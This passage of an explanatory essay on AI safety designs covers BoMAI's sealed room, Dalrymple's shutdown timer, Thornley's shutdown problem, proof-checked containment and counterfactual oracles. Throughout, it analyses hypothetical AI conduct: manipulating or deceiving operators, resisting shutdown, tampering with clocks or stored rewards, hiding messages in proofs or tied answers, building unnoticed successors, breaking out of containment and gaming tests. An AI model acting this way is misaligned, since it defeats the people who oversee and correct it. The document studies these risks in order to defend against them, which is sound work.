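Larger environments generally went with wider networks, but this is weak evidence. The width of one layer is a crude measure of memory, and the people who built these networks were trying to get high scores rather than minimize memory. The two largest environments have states of the same size, yet the network for one is four times as wide as the network for the other. The networks were also built to play a game well, whereas the assumption is about programs that predict what will happen.

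A better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, as the world contains the room. Cohen and colleagues suggest this test but found no existing data for it. They say their ten cases suggest only that people could test the assumption, and don't settle whether it is true.

### Building the box

The proof also needs a room that no information can leave during an episode. Cohen and colleagues sketch one that they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum between the layers. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, surrounds the whole structure. The computer is in the wall of the inner concrete box. The operator can see the screen but cannot reach the computer, and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's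 memory and blows up the structure with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's occupational risk much smaller than a coal miner's or an astronaut's.

Sound is the hardest thing to block, because the glass box needs a solid support, which carries vibration. The proposal would cancel most of that vibration and bury the rest in random noise. It also considers neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. An operator could in theory signal by blocking them, but a human body stops only about one every few years.

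The argument assumes that information can travel only through vibrations, moving matter, light or gravitational waves. One critic in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* objected that a superintelligent system might understand physics better than people do and find another channel. Cohen thought this very unlikely. If anyone discovered such a channel, he would shut BoMAI down or change the room.

The seal removes BoMAI's incentive to gain power in the outside world. If a message could get out at timestep 10 and bring help back by timestep 50, outside power would earn BoMAI more reward in the same episode. The same critic argued that the box should be unnecessary for an AI with no incentive to get out, but BoMAI would have that incentive if the box weren't sealed.

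This matters if the firm makes the operator harder to fool. The critic expected BoMAI to take the easiest route to a high reward, which would usually be manipulating the operator. If that became hard, the easiest route might be breaking out of the room. Cohen agreed that this would follow if the room were not secure, but argued that in a secure room BoMAI would have no use for anything outside, however hard its task was.

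### Before the theorem takes effect

The Eventual Benignity theorem allows any finite number of episodes in which BoMAI plans with a dangerous model, and one such episode could be enough for a disaster. A commenter on the early version argued that this made the theorem weaker than it looked, because trial and error would remove bad models over enough episodes without any special prior. When BoMAI acts on a bad model and the result differs from the model's prediction, the model loses weight.

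Cohen answered that he wanted a result that didn't rely on dangerous trials. His proof showed that BoMAI's predictions about untried actions would become safe without anyone testing them. The commenter replied that this aim went beyond what the theorem established. The published theorem has the same limitation. The memory penalty is a reason to hope BoMAI becomes safe early, but the theorem would still be true if BoMAI became safe only after a million dangerous episodes.

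Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would be safe from early on. It would soon learn that it gets no more reward for an episode once the door opens early, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The designers could teach it this repeatedly during the episodes that the mentor leads. The argument seems right for an agent that hopes to earn new rewards after leaving. It helps less with the stored-number model, because the early openings fit that model too. An agent that expected someone to alter its stored rewards could see the zeros recorded after an early opening as more numbers to change.

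Wei Dai won the largest prize, $120, for raising the concern that simulated beings could manipulate BoMAI. A fairly short program could simulate a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves. Those beings might work out that someone was using their universe to make predictions. They could then predict the operator's behaviour accurately for a long time, until BoMAI gave their model more weight than any other, and afterwards make false predictions that led BoMAI to print something harmful.

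Cohen replied that such a program must include a good prediction method as well as the later betrayal, so the method alone should be simpler and faster. His critics answered that describing beings who would invent the method might take less code than writing out the method itself. In a related exchange with Christiano about the early design, Cohen estimated a chance of perhaps one in five that scheming models would dominate at some stage before the limit. He considered that very high and conceded the point.

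He gave that estimate for a prior that penalised computing time. The later memory penalty would count heavily against a model that had to run a civilisation during each episode. But the civilisation could do most of its thinking between episodes, on the unlimited tape, and carry only a compact set of predictions into each episode.

### Harm that passes through the operator

Even with a benign world-model, BoMAI can still influence the person in the room. Cohen and colleagues regard blackmail as a more serious concern than ordinary deception. Their main reply is that the operator can defeat a threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

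The time limit also makes it harder for BoMAI to prepare a threat. Blackmail is most convincing when the means of doing harm are already in place, but BoMAI would have had to arrange them in an earlier episode, when doing so would have earned it no reward. However, Cohen and colleagues accept that an operator could act for BoMAI unknowingly. Someone who doesn't know that a pump design is harmful, for example, has no reason not to use it.

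Wei Dai pointed out that BoMAI would "hack" the operator's mind to get the maximum reward if it could, perhaps through something like hypnosis or by teaching the operator a worldview in which AIs deserve generous rewards. Cohen accepted that he couldn't guarantee anything about what happened to the operator. He had described BoMAI as "benign", but after this discussion he called it "unambitious" in the paper's title, because that was what he had proved.

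The two disagreed about how dangerous such an operator would be after leaving the room. Wei Dai feared that persuasive but harmful ideas might spread from person to person and do lasting damage to humanity's prospects. BoMAI wouldn't be aiming for this, but the ideas that work best on one operator might also work on other people. Cohen thought an outcome as surprising as a global catastrophe was unlikely unless something was optimising for it.

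Cohen suggested dividing the room in two, with a second person who watches the operator for signs of manipulation and can do nothing except end the episode. If that failed, the designers could change the setup and try again. Wei Dai objected that each time the designers blocked one form of manipulation, BoMAI would look for another, and might eventually find one with catastrophic effects. Cohen didn't accept this. They disagreed about whether failed attempts would usually do little harm, which would make trial and error reasonable, and they left the question open.

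Another commenter asked whether BoMAI could cooperate with itself across episodes. The agent in episode 117 might accept a lower reward to help the agent in episode 118, expecting similar help from the agent in episode 116. Cohen replied that BoMAI considers only what its actions cause. Its actions in episode 117 can't affect rewards in episode 116, and it doesn't count rewards from episode 118. A commenter then imagined BoMAI persuading people to run many copies of episode 117 with high rewards, so that it would probably be in one of those copies. Cohen agreed that a world-model could represent rewards this way. But people could make the copies only after the operator had left the room, so he treated this as another form of the stored-number problem.

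### From a theorem to a working system

BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world, and a vast number of alternatives to it, to learn in the way the theorems require. Its planning would also require too much computation. Even with only two possible actions at each timestep, an episode of 300 timesteps would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible action sequences, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The simulations also raise an ethical problem, because they could include beings that suffer. When a commenter asked how BoMAI would avoid this, Cohen answered that it wouldn't, and that someone would have to add this feature.

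Cohen and colleagues compare BoMAI to minimax, the rule for playing a game perfectly by considering every possible continuation. Nobody can apply minimax fully to chess, but it came before practical programs such as AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go. The researchers hope that designers who find a practical approximation to general intelligence can add the sealed room, episodic reward and memory penalty to it.

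The room and the episodic reward would be easier to apply to a language model than the memory penalty. A firm could lock the model in a room and stop its rewards when the door opens, but it wouldn't have a list of world-models whose starting weights it could set. Cohen expected practical versions to replace the exhaustive search with an approximation, something like the selective search that game-playing programs use. He warned that designers would have to check whether each change broke the safety result, most plausibly by letting a part of the system develop goals of its own.

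## Can an agent's goal be made to end at a fixed time?

BoMAI can earn reward only until the door of its sealed room opens, so its cutoff depends on the room. In 2022 the AI safety researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple described a way to write the cutoff into the agent's goal. The agent earns reward for its task until a set time, then receives a large penalty if it hasn't shut down. Dalrymple presumed the idea wasn't new but thought it should be better known. The method works if the agent maximises the reward its designers specify, and the proof takes only a few lines.

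### A task and a check

In most theoretical work on agents, the same event earns the same reward whenever it happens, apart from discounting. Dalrymple lets the reward depend on the clock. Write Rₜ(s, a) for the reward from taking action a in state s at step t. A time-bounded goal consists of a number of steps, τ (tau), and a reward function for each of them. The agent's total is

U = R₀(s₀, a₀) + R₁(s₁, a₁) + … + R_(τ−1)(s_(τ−1), a_(τ−1))

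Like BoMAI's total, it is undiscounted and stops at the last step. Designers can also put two such goals in sequence, so the agent works for one set of rewards during the first τ₁ steps and another during the next τ₂.

The shutdown timer joins a task to a check. Suppose the task pays between L and H at each step. If the agent is off at the check, it gets 0. If it is still running, it gets

−C × τ₁ × (H − L)

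where C is a number greater than 1 that the designers choose. The check can last a single step.

Dalrymple's example is a robot that has ten minutes to fold laundry. Suppose it acts once a second, for 600 steps, and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. With C at 100, the penalty is 100 × 600 × 1 = 60,000, which is 100 times the most the robot could earn by folding.

The theorem is that an optimal agent shuts down in time with a probability of at least 1 − 1/C, here 99%, as long as some policy can shut down with certainty. To see why, suppose the robot's best policy shut down only 98% of the time. Even with perfect folding it would earn 600, and a 2% chance of losing 60,000 costs 1,200 on average, so it could expect −600 at most. A policy that is certain to shut down earns at least 0, even if it never folds a shirt. The 98% policy therefore can't be the best one. In general, if the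 probability of shutdown p is below 1 − 1/C, then

τ₁H − (1 − p) × C × τ₁(H − L) < τ₁H − τ₁(H − L) = τ₁L

The left side is the highest expected reward the unreliable policy can have, and τ₁L is the lowest reward a policy certain to shut down can get.

No real machine is certain to shut down. If the most reliable policy available shuts down in time with probability q, then by the same argument an optimal policy does so with probability at least q − 1/C. With C = 100, a robot whose most reliable policy succeeds 99.9% of the time would shut down in time with a probability of at least 98.9%. The theorem covers only optimal policies, and a trained system may have learned a different goal from the one its designers wrote down.

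### Planning backwards from the cutoff

An agent with a time limit has to value the same situation differently at different times. An unfolded shirt is an opportunity at minute two and useless at the last second. Dalrymple therefore makes time an input to the agent's estimates of value, which follow the finite-horizon Bellman equation. For an agent that can see the whole state, it reads

Q(t, s, a) = Rₜ(s, a) + E[max over a′ of Q(t + 1, s′, a′)]

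Q(t, s, a) is the most reward the agent can still expect at step t if it takes action a in state s. E averages over the possible next states s′, and the maximum picks the best action a′ in each. Q is 0 after the check, so an algorithm can compute Q by starting at the end and working backwards.

Suppose the robot's shutdown command works nine times in ten, and the robot can't fold while giving it. With one second left, the expected loss is 60,000 if the robot does nothing and 6,000 if it tries the command. With two seconds left, it can try twice, which reduces the expected loss to 600. With five seconds left, five tries reduce it to 0.6. A sixth try would reduce the loss by only another 0.54, to 0.06, but would use a second of folding worth 1. The robot therefore folds until five seconds remain, then gives the command until it works. It fails once in 100,000 runs, far below the theorem's upper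 bound.

In many reinforcement learning programs, the agent can't observe how much time remains. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) use a small example in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* to show why this is a problem. An agent can wait and receive no reward, or jump into a trap, which earns it a reward of 1 but then a penalty of 1 at every later step. The best plan is to jump just before time runs out. An agent that can't observe the remaining time can't learn this plan, so the best it can do is never jump.

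In another experiment, they trained a simulated one-legged hopper to travel as far as possible. When they gave it the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward at the end, which they call a "photo finish". It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. Training actually produced this indifference to later damage, which is harmless here but could also lead to a reckless pump design.

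A time-limited agent may still seek power that helps before the cutoff. Dalrymple assumes that taking over the world would take at least a day, so a robot with ten minutes has no reason to begin. But suppose the robot could make itself safe from interruption in two minutes, a fifth of its folding time. If an early shutdown would lose it all its reward, this is worth doing when the robot thinks there is more than a 20% chance that someone will otherwise switch it off early. If people would typically switch it off halfway through, it would lose only half its reward, and the threshold would rise to 40%.

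An agent with no time limit can have reason to delay its present task to prevent even a very unlikely shutdown, because it would lose all the reward it could ever earn. The chance of shutdown would have to be much higher to give a time-limited agent the same reason.

### Why the cutoff must not move

A ten-minute limit can mean that the robot counts reward until a fixed time, such as 12:10, or that at every moment it counts reward over the next ten minutes. In the second case, the cutoff keeps moving forward, so the robot never reaches it.

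For the overnight design system, a moving window would defeat the purpose of the time limit. If the system starts at 20:00 with a ten-hour window, a fixed window closes at 6:00, but a moving window already extends to 9:00 when the clock reaches 23:00. If the engineers' verdict earns any reward, the system can then spend the rest of the night working on persuading them.

A moving window also gives the agent preferences that conflict over time. Suppose that at noon the laundry robot can run down its battery to fold two extra shirts by 12:05, but doing so would prevent it from folding ten shirts between 12:11 and 12:15. It runs down the battery because those ten shirts fall outside its window at noon. By 12:05 the window includes them, and the robot would undo its choice if it could.

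If an agent's time horizon moves forward with it, the agent can postpone a reward forever. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that counts only two steps at a time and faces a reward that grows slightly with each step it waits. At the first step, it plans to wait and collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step, it also counts the larger reward available at the third, so it waits again. This repeats at every step, and the agent never earns anything.

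Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's preferences stay consistent if and only if the relative weights of the remaining rewards never change. A two-step moving window fails this test because at step 1 it gives full weight to step 2 and none to step 3, but at step 2 it weights them equally. A fixed window that ends between 12:08 and 12:12 passes because it always gives full weight to a reward at 12:08 and none to a reward at 12:12. Among rules that depend only on how far away a reward is, exponential discounting is the only one that passes. A fixed window can pass without exponential discounting because its weights depend on the actual time of the reward, so the agent needs a clock.

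The problem was known before anyone proposed a shutdown timer. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that an agent with a moving horizon can change its mind. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) avoids this by giving the agent a fixed lifetime, after which it doesn't care what happens and is presumably retired.

A moving window may not stay short. If an agent takes account of what it will decide tomorrow, it has to look as far ahead as it will look then, which is one day further than it looks today. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) notes that repeating this step pushes the horizon into the distant future. A robot that could rewrite its own goal might instead stop its window from moving. At noon it cares only about rewards before 12:10, so it would gain by fixing its cutoff at 12:10. Designers who want a fixed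 cutoff should specify one rather than rely on the agent to do so.

In ordinary use, inconsistency often does little harm to performance. Lattimore and Hutter observe that many game-playing programs look a fixed number of moves ahead, and that serious trouble seems rare. In *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a time-consistent learner did better in 33 of 50 Atari games than an inconsistent one that also knew the time, a modest advantage based on three runs per game. The stronger reason for a fixed cutoff is that a moving window eventually includes the inspection.

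A fixed cutoff requires the designers to know in advance how long the task should take. In a variant, the agent chooses its own stopping time T, and λ (lambda) is subtracted from its reward for each second it runs. It therefore maximises U(T) − λT, where U(T) is the value of its work at T. If the work is worth between 0 and 600 and λ is 0.5, the agent gains nothing by continuing beyond 1,200 seconds (20 minutes). The designers could then schedule the inspection for any time after that.

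### Doubt about the clock or the shutdown

Critics soon asked what the agent would do if it was unsure of the time. Before the cutoff, this uncertainty should make the laundry robot stop early. Another second of folding adds at most 1 to its reward, and missing the check reduces its reward by 60,000, so it should stop once another second would add more than one in 60,000 to its chance of missing the check. The robot would fold less laundry, but this seems harmless.

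Doubt about whether the shutdown worked is harder to deal with. Suppose the robot thinks its command has a one in 10,000 chance of failing. That risk lowers its expected score by 6 points, so it would give up as much as six seconds of folding to eliminate the risk. It might build a device that cuts its power if it is still running. The robot would then have a reason to keep influencing the world after it was supposed to stop.

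Dalrymple replied that the theorem already assumes a policy that shuts down with certainty, so the robot needs no such insurance. But a careful reasoner never gives a claim about the world a probability of exactly 1, so the robot would always have some doubt. He also replied that building the device would usually not be worth it, provided the designers didn't set C too high. With C at 10,000, the same doubt would subtract 600 points, everything the robot could earn by folding. Raising C therefore improves the theorem's guarantee but also gives the agent more reason to insure itself.

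The second reply assumes that the robot has something better to do. If it finishes the laundry after five minutes and has nothing else to do, it might as well spend the other five guarding against failure. Dalrymple agreed that combining the timer with a goal the agent can fully satisfy would probably help, perhaps with a rule that it should then use as little energy as possible. The construction answers this objection only if shutdown is very reliable and spare time has another use.

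An agent might also tamper with its clock. Dalrymple argues that an optimal agent wouldn't, because a robot that set its clock back would keep folding past the real cutoff and incur the penalty. This is right if the penalty depends on the real time. But if the program that calculates the reward reads a clock that the robot can change, setting it back would postpone the penalty and earn more reward for folding. As with BoMAI's stored rewards, the danger is that someone can alter the record, so the reward program needs a clock that the agent can't change.

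Leaving an agent running after its cutoff is also risky because the agent may doubt that the cutoff has passed. Suppose it thinks there is a one in a million chance that its clock is fast and the window is still open. If the window has closed, nothing it does affects its reward, so it will plan as though the window were open. A timer helps because it gives the agent a reason to switch itself off while its actions can still affect its reward.

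### Successors without a time limit

The check in Dalrymple's timer covers only the robot itself. If a second robot would speed up the folding, one that runs forever is as useful before 12:10 as one that stops then. The first robot has no particular reason to prefer a lasting helper, but the penalty doesn't discourage it from building one if that happens to be easier.

Researchers recognised this difficulty early. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), the 2015 paper that introduced the term "corrigible" for agents that accept correction already required such agents to ensure that any new agents they created were corrigible too.

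The designers could count the robot as off only if everything it has built is also off, but they would then have to define what it has built. A second robot clearly counts. It is less clear whether to count a scheduled script or a company that the robot has paid to do something next week. One suggestion is to leave this to a hypothetical person who sees the state of the world at the cutoff and judges whether the robot and all its successors are off. A program would have to predict that judgement, and the robot would gain by building successors that the hypothetical person wouldn't notice.

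The danger is smaller if the agent only copies itself, because an exact copy has the same goal. But the designers need to set the cutoff as a fixed time, not a countdown. If every copy gets ten minutes from its own start, a copy made at minute nine runs until minute nineteen and can make another copy at minute eighteen. If the goal ends at 12:10, all the copies stop counting reward at the same moment.

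### Trade with those who plan further ahead

Other parties may care about what happens after the agent's cutoff and be willing to help the agent before then in exchange for later benefits. One critic imagined the laundry robot building a long-lived AI that would seize many resources. The robot has no use for those resources, but it could promise them to someone who helps it fold laundry in the next ten minutes.

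Dalrymple accepted this and added trade to his list of limitations. His timer doesn't give an agent new reasons to seek long-term power, but other agents can still give it such reasons.

A time limit makes some bargains harder. The robot has no reason to keep a promise that falls due after 12:10, so a sensible buyer would pay only for something the robot does before then, such as installing a program or handing over a password. This restriction may not help much, since sending a password takes a second. BoMAI's sealed room does better because it stops outsiders from sending the agent offers or payments during the episode.

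Short-lived agents might also trade with each other. Suppose a firm runs many robots with overlapping ten-minute windows. One that stops at 12:10 gives a spare computer to one that stops at 12:15, in return for help with the folding. The second robot accepts the computer because it can later trade it to a third. Similarly, people accept money because they expect others to accept it later. Together, the robots could accumulate resources for years, even though none of them plans beyond its own window.

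The timer doesn't prevent this either, but its designers could make the chain harder to form. If each robot stops before the next one starts, the second can't help the first in time. This works only if nobody else can hold the payment in the meantime, and a firm that runs thousands of robots at once would lose a lot by running them one at a time. A known final date might also discourage the trade, because the last robot would have no one to sell the computer to, and the one before it could foresee this. But the computer might be useful in itself, and a firm that keeps starting new robots has no final date.

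### Imitating people who plan ahead

The task reward can also favour long-term planning directly. Suppose the designers reward the laundry robot for how closely its behaviour matches a good launderer's. A human launderer might hide a scorch mark to keep a customer, or save money to buy out a competitor. The robot has no use for next year's customers, but it would earn reward now for imitating this behaviour.

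The construction does not solve this problem, as Dalrymple acknowledges. The reward arrives before the cutoff, and the robot earns it by doing exactly what the designers asked for. The designers could avoid the problem by rewarding folded shirts instead of resemblance to a person. That is easy for laundry but much harder for tasks where human behaviour is the best available description of good work.

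### Timers, buttons and lifespans

A shutdown timer is easier to build than a shutdown button because the agent can't stop a set time from arriving, whereas it may be able to influence whether someone presses a button. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) sets out what a button requires: the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, shouldn't try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently.

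A useful agent will usually have a preference about the button. Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts. It may run for a short or a long time, finds between 0 and 5 facts, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Pairing each possible short run with each possible long run gives 36 pairs. If the agent's preferences are transitive and complete (for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent), it can lack a preference in at most six of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one of the two runs, so it may gain by preventing or causing the button press.

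Thornley also proves that more patient agents will give up more now to control the button later. A time limit restricts how much an agent can gain by doing so. With 420 seconds left, the laundry robot could lose as many as 420 points to an early shutdown, and it would resist if resisting lost it fewer points than that. With five seconds left, it could lose at most 5 points. An operator who sees the robot ruining clothes at minute three still can't rely on the timer to keep it from resisting shutdown. Dalrymple calls this "a very limited kind of corrigibility", since the operator has no say once the robot has started.

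Near the cutoff, the timer gives the robot an incentive to be switched off. If its shutdown command fails and a person is standing nearby, it can gain up to 60,000 points by getting that person to unplug it. It could ask, but it could also deceive them, for example by pretending to be on fire. The penalty gives the agent a reason to manipulate people that a plain cutoff wouldn't create. This should matter only when the shutdown command is unreliable, which is another reason to give the agent several ways to shut down.

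Researchers disagree about whether an agent should ever try to bring about its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the rule against causing shutdown requests, because an agent might rightly encourage people to stop it if its actions would lead to catastrophe. It requires only that agents not try to prevent such requests in specified circumstances. A robot that asks for help with a jammed switch would meet this requirement, but so would one that pretends to be on fire to get people to shut it down.

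An older method lets an agent change goals at a set time without preparing for the change. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate it in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) with a robot at a concert venue. Its job at the door is to give wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and later it earns reward at the bar for serving people with wristbands. If it maximises the sum of both rewards, it gives everyone a wristband, because this earns about 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 for doing the door job properly.

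Their remedy is a corrective reward at the moment of the switch. This cancels the reward the robot could expect from working at the bar and replaces it with what the robot could have expected from continuing under the old reward. The robot then does the door job properly and doesn't resist the switch. But until the switch, it acts as though the old goal would continue. A laundry robot of this kind might spend its ten minutes securing a power supply for years of folding and then stop without resisting, whereas Dalrymple's robot has no reason to plan for those years. Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that their agent would lose nothing by deleting the corrective reward, so the arrangement isn't stable.

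Thornley's own approach is to give up complete preferences. He mentions it as work in progress and has since developed it into a proposal for agents that have preferences only between lifespans of the same length. Such an agent prefers a ten-minute run with 50 shirts to a ten-minute run with 40, but has no preference between either of them and any twenty-minute run, however many shirts it produces. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* reports a first attempt to train this pattern of preferences.

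He argues that these agents won't pay to change when they shut down. In one of his examples, an agent that makes paper clips can allow a shutdown or resist it:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Clips if early | Clips if late | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because resisting is worth 1.8 to it and allowing shutdown is worth only 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each lifespan. Allowing shutdown gives it one more clip whether it stops early or late, so it allows shutdown. It can still work for years and invest for the long term, unlike an agent with a ten-minute limit. The same reasoning can make it reckless, since it ignores the chance that a bad action will lead people to shut it down. If stealing brings in more money than working, whatever the agent's lifespan,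 it steals and then lets people switch it off.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) lists time-bounded objectives and Thornley's kind of preferences as separate ways to remove an agent's incentive to avoid shutdown. In the overnight design system, they would have nearly opposite effects. With a cutoff at 6:00, the system has no reason to sway the engineers at 9:00, but it may resist being stopped at 3:00. Thornley's agent would let the engineers stop it at 3:00, but if it were still running at 9:00 and gained anything from their approval, it would have a reason to win them over.

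## Who gives the reward if nobody has yet examined the output?

A timer or a sealed door can end an agent's reward, but something still has to determine how much reward the agent gets before then. The best evidence about a design usually comes later, when engineers read, build and use it. The strictest time limit ends the reward before any of that happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whose operators always switch it off before anyone sees the answer. They call this version safe but "totally useless", because it has no reason to manipulate its readers but also none to answer well.

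Designers have four main ways to give a reward anyway:

| What sets the reward | What the agent can still gain by manipulating | Tasks that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A program inside the seal | The program, through gaps in its tests or specification | Those whose results a program can check before the cutoff |
| (b) A person sealed in with the agent | That person | Those that someone can judge from inside the room |
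| (c) An overseer who approves each action before it takes effect | The overseer, until the approval is final | Those whose plans the overseer can judge in advance |
| (d) Real outcomes, in randomly chosen runs whose output nobody reads | The grading system, and any outcome the agent can influence without being read | Questions with a measurable answer that stays useful once people have read it |

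### A program that checks the work

The overnight design system uses the first arrangement, so it has an incentive to exploit errors in its simulation. Test suites create a similar incentive. If an agent earns reward for each of 200 tests that its software passes, it can earn the full reward by writing software that recognises the 200 inputs and returns the expected results, without solving the general problem.

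A mathematical proof can cover every case instead of 200. David Dalrymple, who described the shutdown timer, also directs a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA that relies on proofs. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, he describes how people might use a system too dangerous to connect to the internet or even to talk to:

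1. People state a problem in a formal language so that it has exactly one best solution.
2. The contained system produces a solution and a proof that the solution is correct and unique.
3. A program inside the container checks the proof.
4. If the proof passes, the solution comes out and the proof stays inside.

The uniqueness requirement stops the system from choosing between equally good answers. If 1,000 housings tie for the top score, picking one of them can convey about 10 bits of information. Over 100 nights that is 1,000 bits, enough for a text message of about 125 characters. The system could also choose one of the few tied designs with a hidden flaw. If only one housing satisfies the specification, the system can do neither. It can still withhold an answer, but that conveys very little information.

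The proof has to stay inside the container because a correct solution can have many proofs, and the system could hide a message in its choice of proof. If people don't trust the container's checker, Dalrymple suggests sending encrypted copies of the proof to five other computing clusters. Different checkers would verify it there, and the operators would then destroy it.

Dalrymple wants the container to limit the system's influence even if the system has strange goals, and he doesn't assume that its reward window is short. But the same proof check could supply a time-limited agent's reward, for example 1 if the proof passes before the cutoff and 0 if it doesn't.

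A proof shows only that the solution meets the specification. If the engineers leave out vibration, the lightest housing that meets their specification will probably have thin walls exactly where vibration requires thick ones. So people must check that the system has proved the right theorem. Dalrymple thinks this is much easier than finding the solution, though not trivial. He imagines large teams signing off on small pieces of a specification, much as software companies review code. Language models could help by searching for outcomes that satisfy the specification but would distress people.

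At the time of the interview, the work was mostly theoretical. About 57 mathematicians were developing a language that could express real engineering problems, and Dalrymple hoped for a demonstration around 2028 in a few fields, such as electricity grid balancing. A person still has to judge the results of tasks that nobody knows how to score with a program, such as proposing promising research.

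### People who judge before the cutoff

BoMAI's operator reads the output before typing the reward, so the first inspection happens while BoMAI can still earn reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that correctness then matters only as far as the operator can recognise it.

Even a careful operator may reward wrong answers, because the agent can search for the operator's mistakes. Suppose an agent can think of 1,000 answers to a question, of which ten are correct, and the operator would approve 95% of the correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones. About ten correct answers and 20 wrong ones would then earn full reward. An agent that can predict the operator's verdict has no reward-based reason to prefer the correct ones, so if it picks at random among the answers that would pass, it is wrong about two thirds of the time. On a harder question, with only one correct answer among the 1,000,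 it would be wrong about 95% of the time, even though the operator would still reject 98% of wrong answers.

An overseer who approves actions before they take effect faces the same problem. In this arrangement, which MONA uses, an engineer might read a proposal for a new pattern of ribs on the pump housing and give it 0.8 for how useful she expects it to be. The score stays at 0.8 whatever happens when the firm casts the housing. The agent therefore gains nothing from a trick whose later effects she didn't foresee, but it gains by making her overestimate a proposal. It also has little reason to propose a good pattern if she can't see why it would work.

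She can judge better than BoMAI's operator, because she can consult colleagues, look things up and run tests before she decides. But she can also act on what she reads before she enters the score. If a proposal persuades her to give the system access to the firm's servers, the system could use that access to raise the score. BoMAI's operator can't give it that kind of help from inside a sealed room.

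Restricting the agent to short answers can also protect the people who judge it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's "low-bandwidth oracle" must choose from a list of answers that people think are safe, such as the names of companies on a stock exchange. The reward comes after people have read the answer and acted on it, so this design doesn't depend on an early cutoff. The oracle might still name a company because the announcement itself will raise the share price.

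The timing of rewards matters if people use several of these oracles. Suppose any message of up to 5 bits is safe, and a firm asks two oracles for 5 bits each. If the firm combines the messages before either oracle has received its reward, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message and gain from the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke would therefore settle the first oracle's reward before running the second, which is only possible if someone can check half an answer.

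### An error found too late

Cohen and colleagues reply that people can correct convincing but wrong answers by trial and error. They are clearly right about some errors. If a housing bursts on the test bench the next morning, the firm loses a day and the operator knows what to look for the following night.

Now suppose the housing has a weakness that produces cracks only after 18 months of use. The firm installs 40 pumps a week, so about 3,100 are in service when the first one cracks. The operator learns what a failure on the test bench would have taught him, but with much worse consequences. By then he has approved more than 500 other designs without knowing about this weakness, and the firm has to check them all. If the pumps carry a toxic chemical, the firm may not be able to repair the damage.

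Cohen and colleagues suggest asking BoMAI in a later episode to argue against the design. This might reveal the weakness early, but a convincing argument may be weak evidence that the design is flawed. Suppose one design in ten is flawed, and BoMAI can persuade the operator to reject 90% of the flawed designs and 60% of the sound ones. When it succeeds, the probability that the design is flawed rises only from 10% to about 14%. The method becomes useful if the operator is much better at spotting bad criticism than bad designs, which may be true in some fields.

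They also make an exception to their reply, since tinkering "is not a viable response to existentially dangerous failure modes". They don't count ordinary deception among these, because BoMAI has no goals outside the room. But the damage from a wrong answer depends on what people do with it. A mistaken assurance that a modified virus can't spread could be disastrous even if the agent that gave it cared only about that afternoon's reward.

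Trial and error is therefore a good reply when people can discover a mistake before they rely too heavily on the answer. The time limit helps because the firm can inspect the output for as long as it likes after the cutoff without giving the agent a reason to influence the inspection. The engineers could run a housing under extreme loads for three months to imitate years of wear, though the firm would have to wait for its pumps and the test would have to reproduce the right kind of wear.

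### Rewards from runs that nobody reads

What happens to a housing in use is better evidence than an engineer's opinion of it. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, the design that answers as if nobody would ever read it, gets its reward from real outcomes without giving the oracle a reason to influence its readers. It works as follows:

1. People ask about a quantity F that they can measure later, and the oracle answers with a number, o.
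2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure, and it happens rarely.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and its episode ends. People then read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and gives the reward.

The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

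where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the highest score on average by reporting the value it really expects. One example is −(F − o)². The best answer is then E(F | erasure), the value the oracle expects F to have if nobody reads its answer.

Suppose the engineering firm asks how many of its next 1,000 pumps will come back for repair within a month. The oracle expects 60, the chance of an erasure is 5%, and the score is 1 − ((F − o)/100)². If 60 pumps come back, an answer of 60 scores 1 in an erasure, so its average reward is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. An answer of 10 would please the engineers and perhaps persuade them to give the oracle more computers, but it scores only 0.75 in an erasure, so its average reward is 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375. Pleasing the engineers adds nothing to the reward, because the reward is 0 whenever they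 read the answer.

The random draw that decides which answers to examine should come after the AI has answered. Paul Christiano makes this point in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* about a closely related method, in which people grade a random sample of a system's decisions. If the system can't predict which decisions people will grade, it can't behave well only in those cases.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction was erased before anyone saw it, each company made a fixed profit between 0 and 25. If investors saw it, the company made 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero in the runs where the prediction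 was erased, but not in those where it was published.

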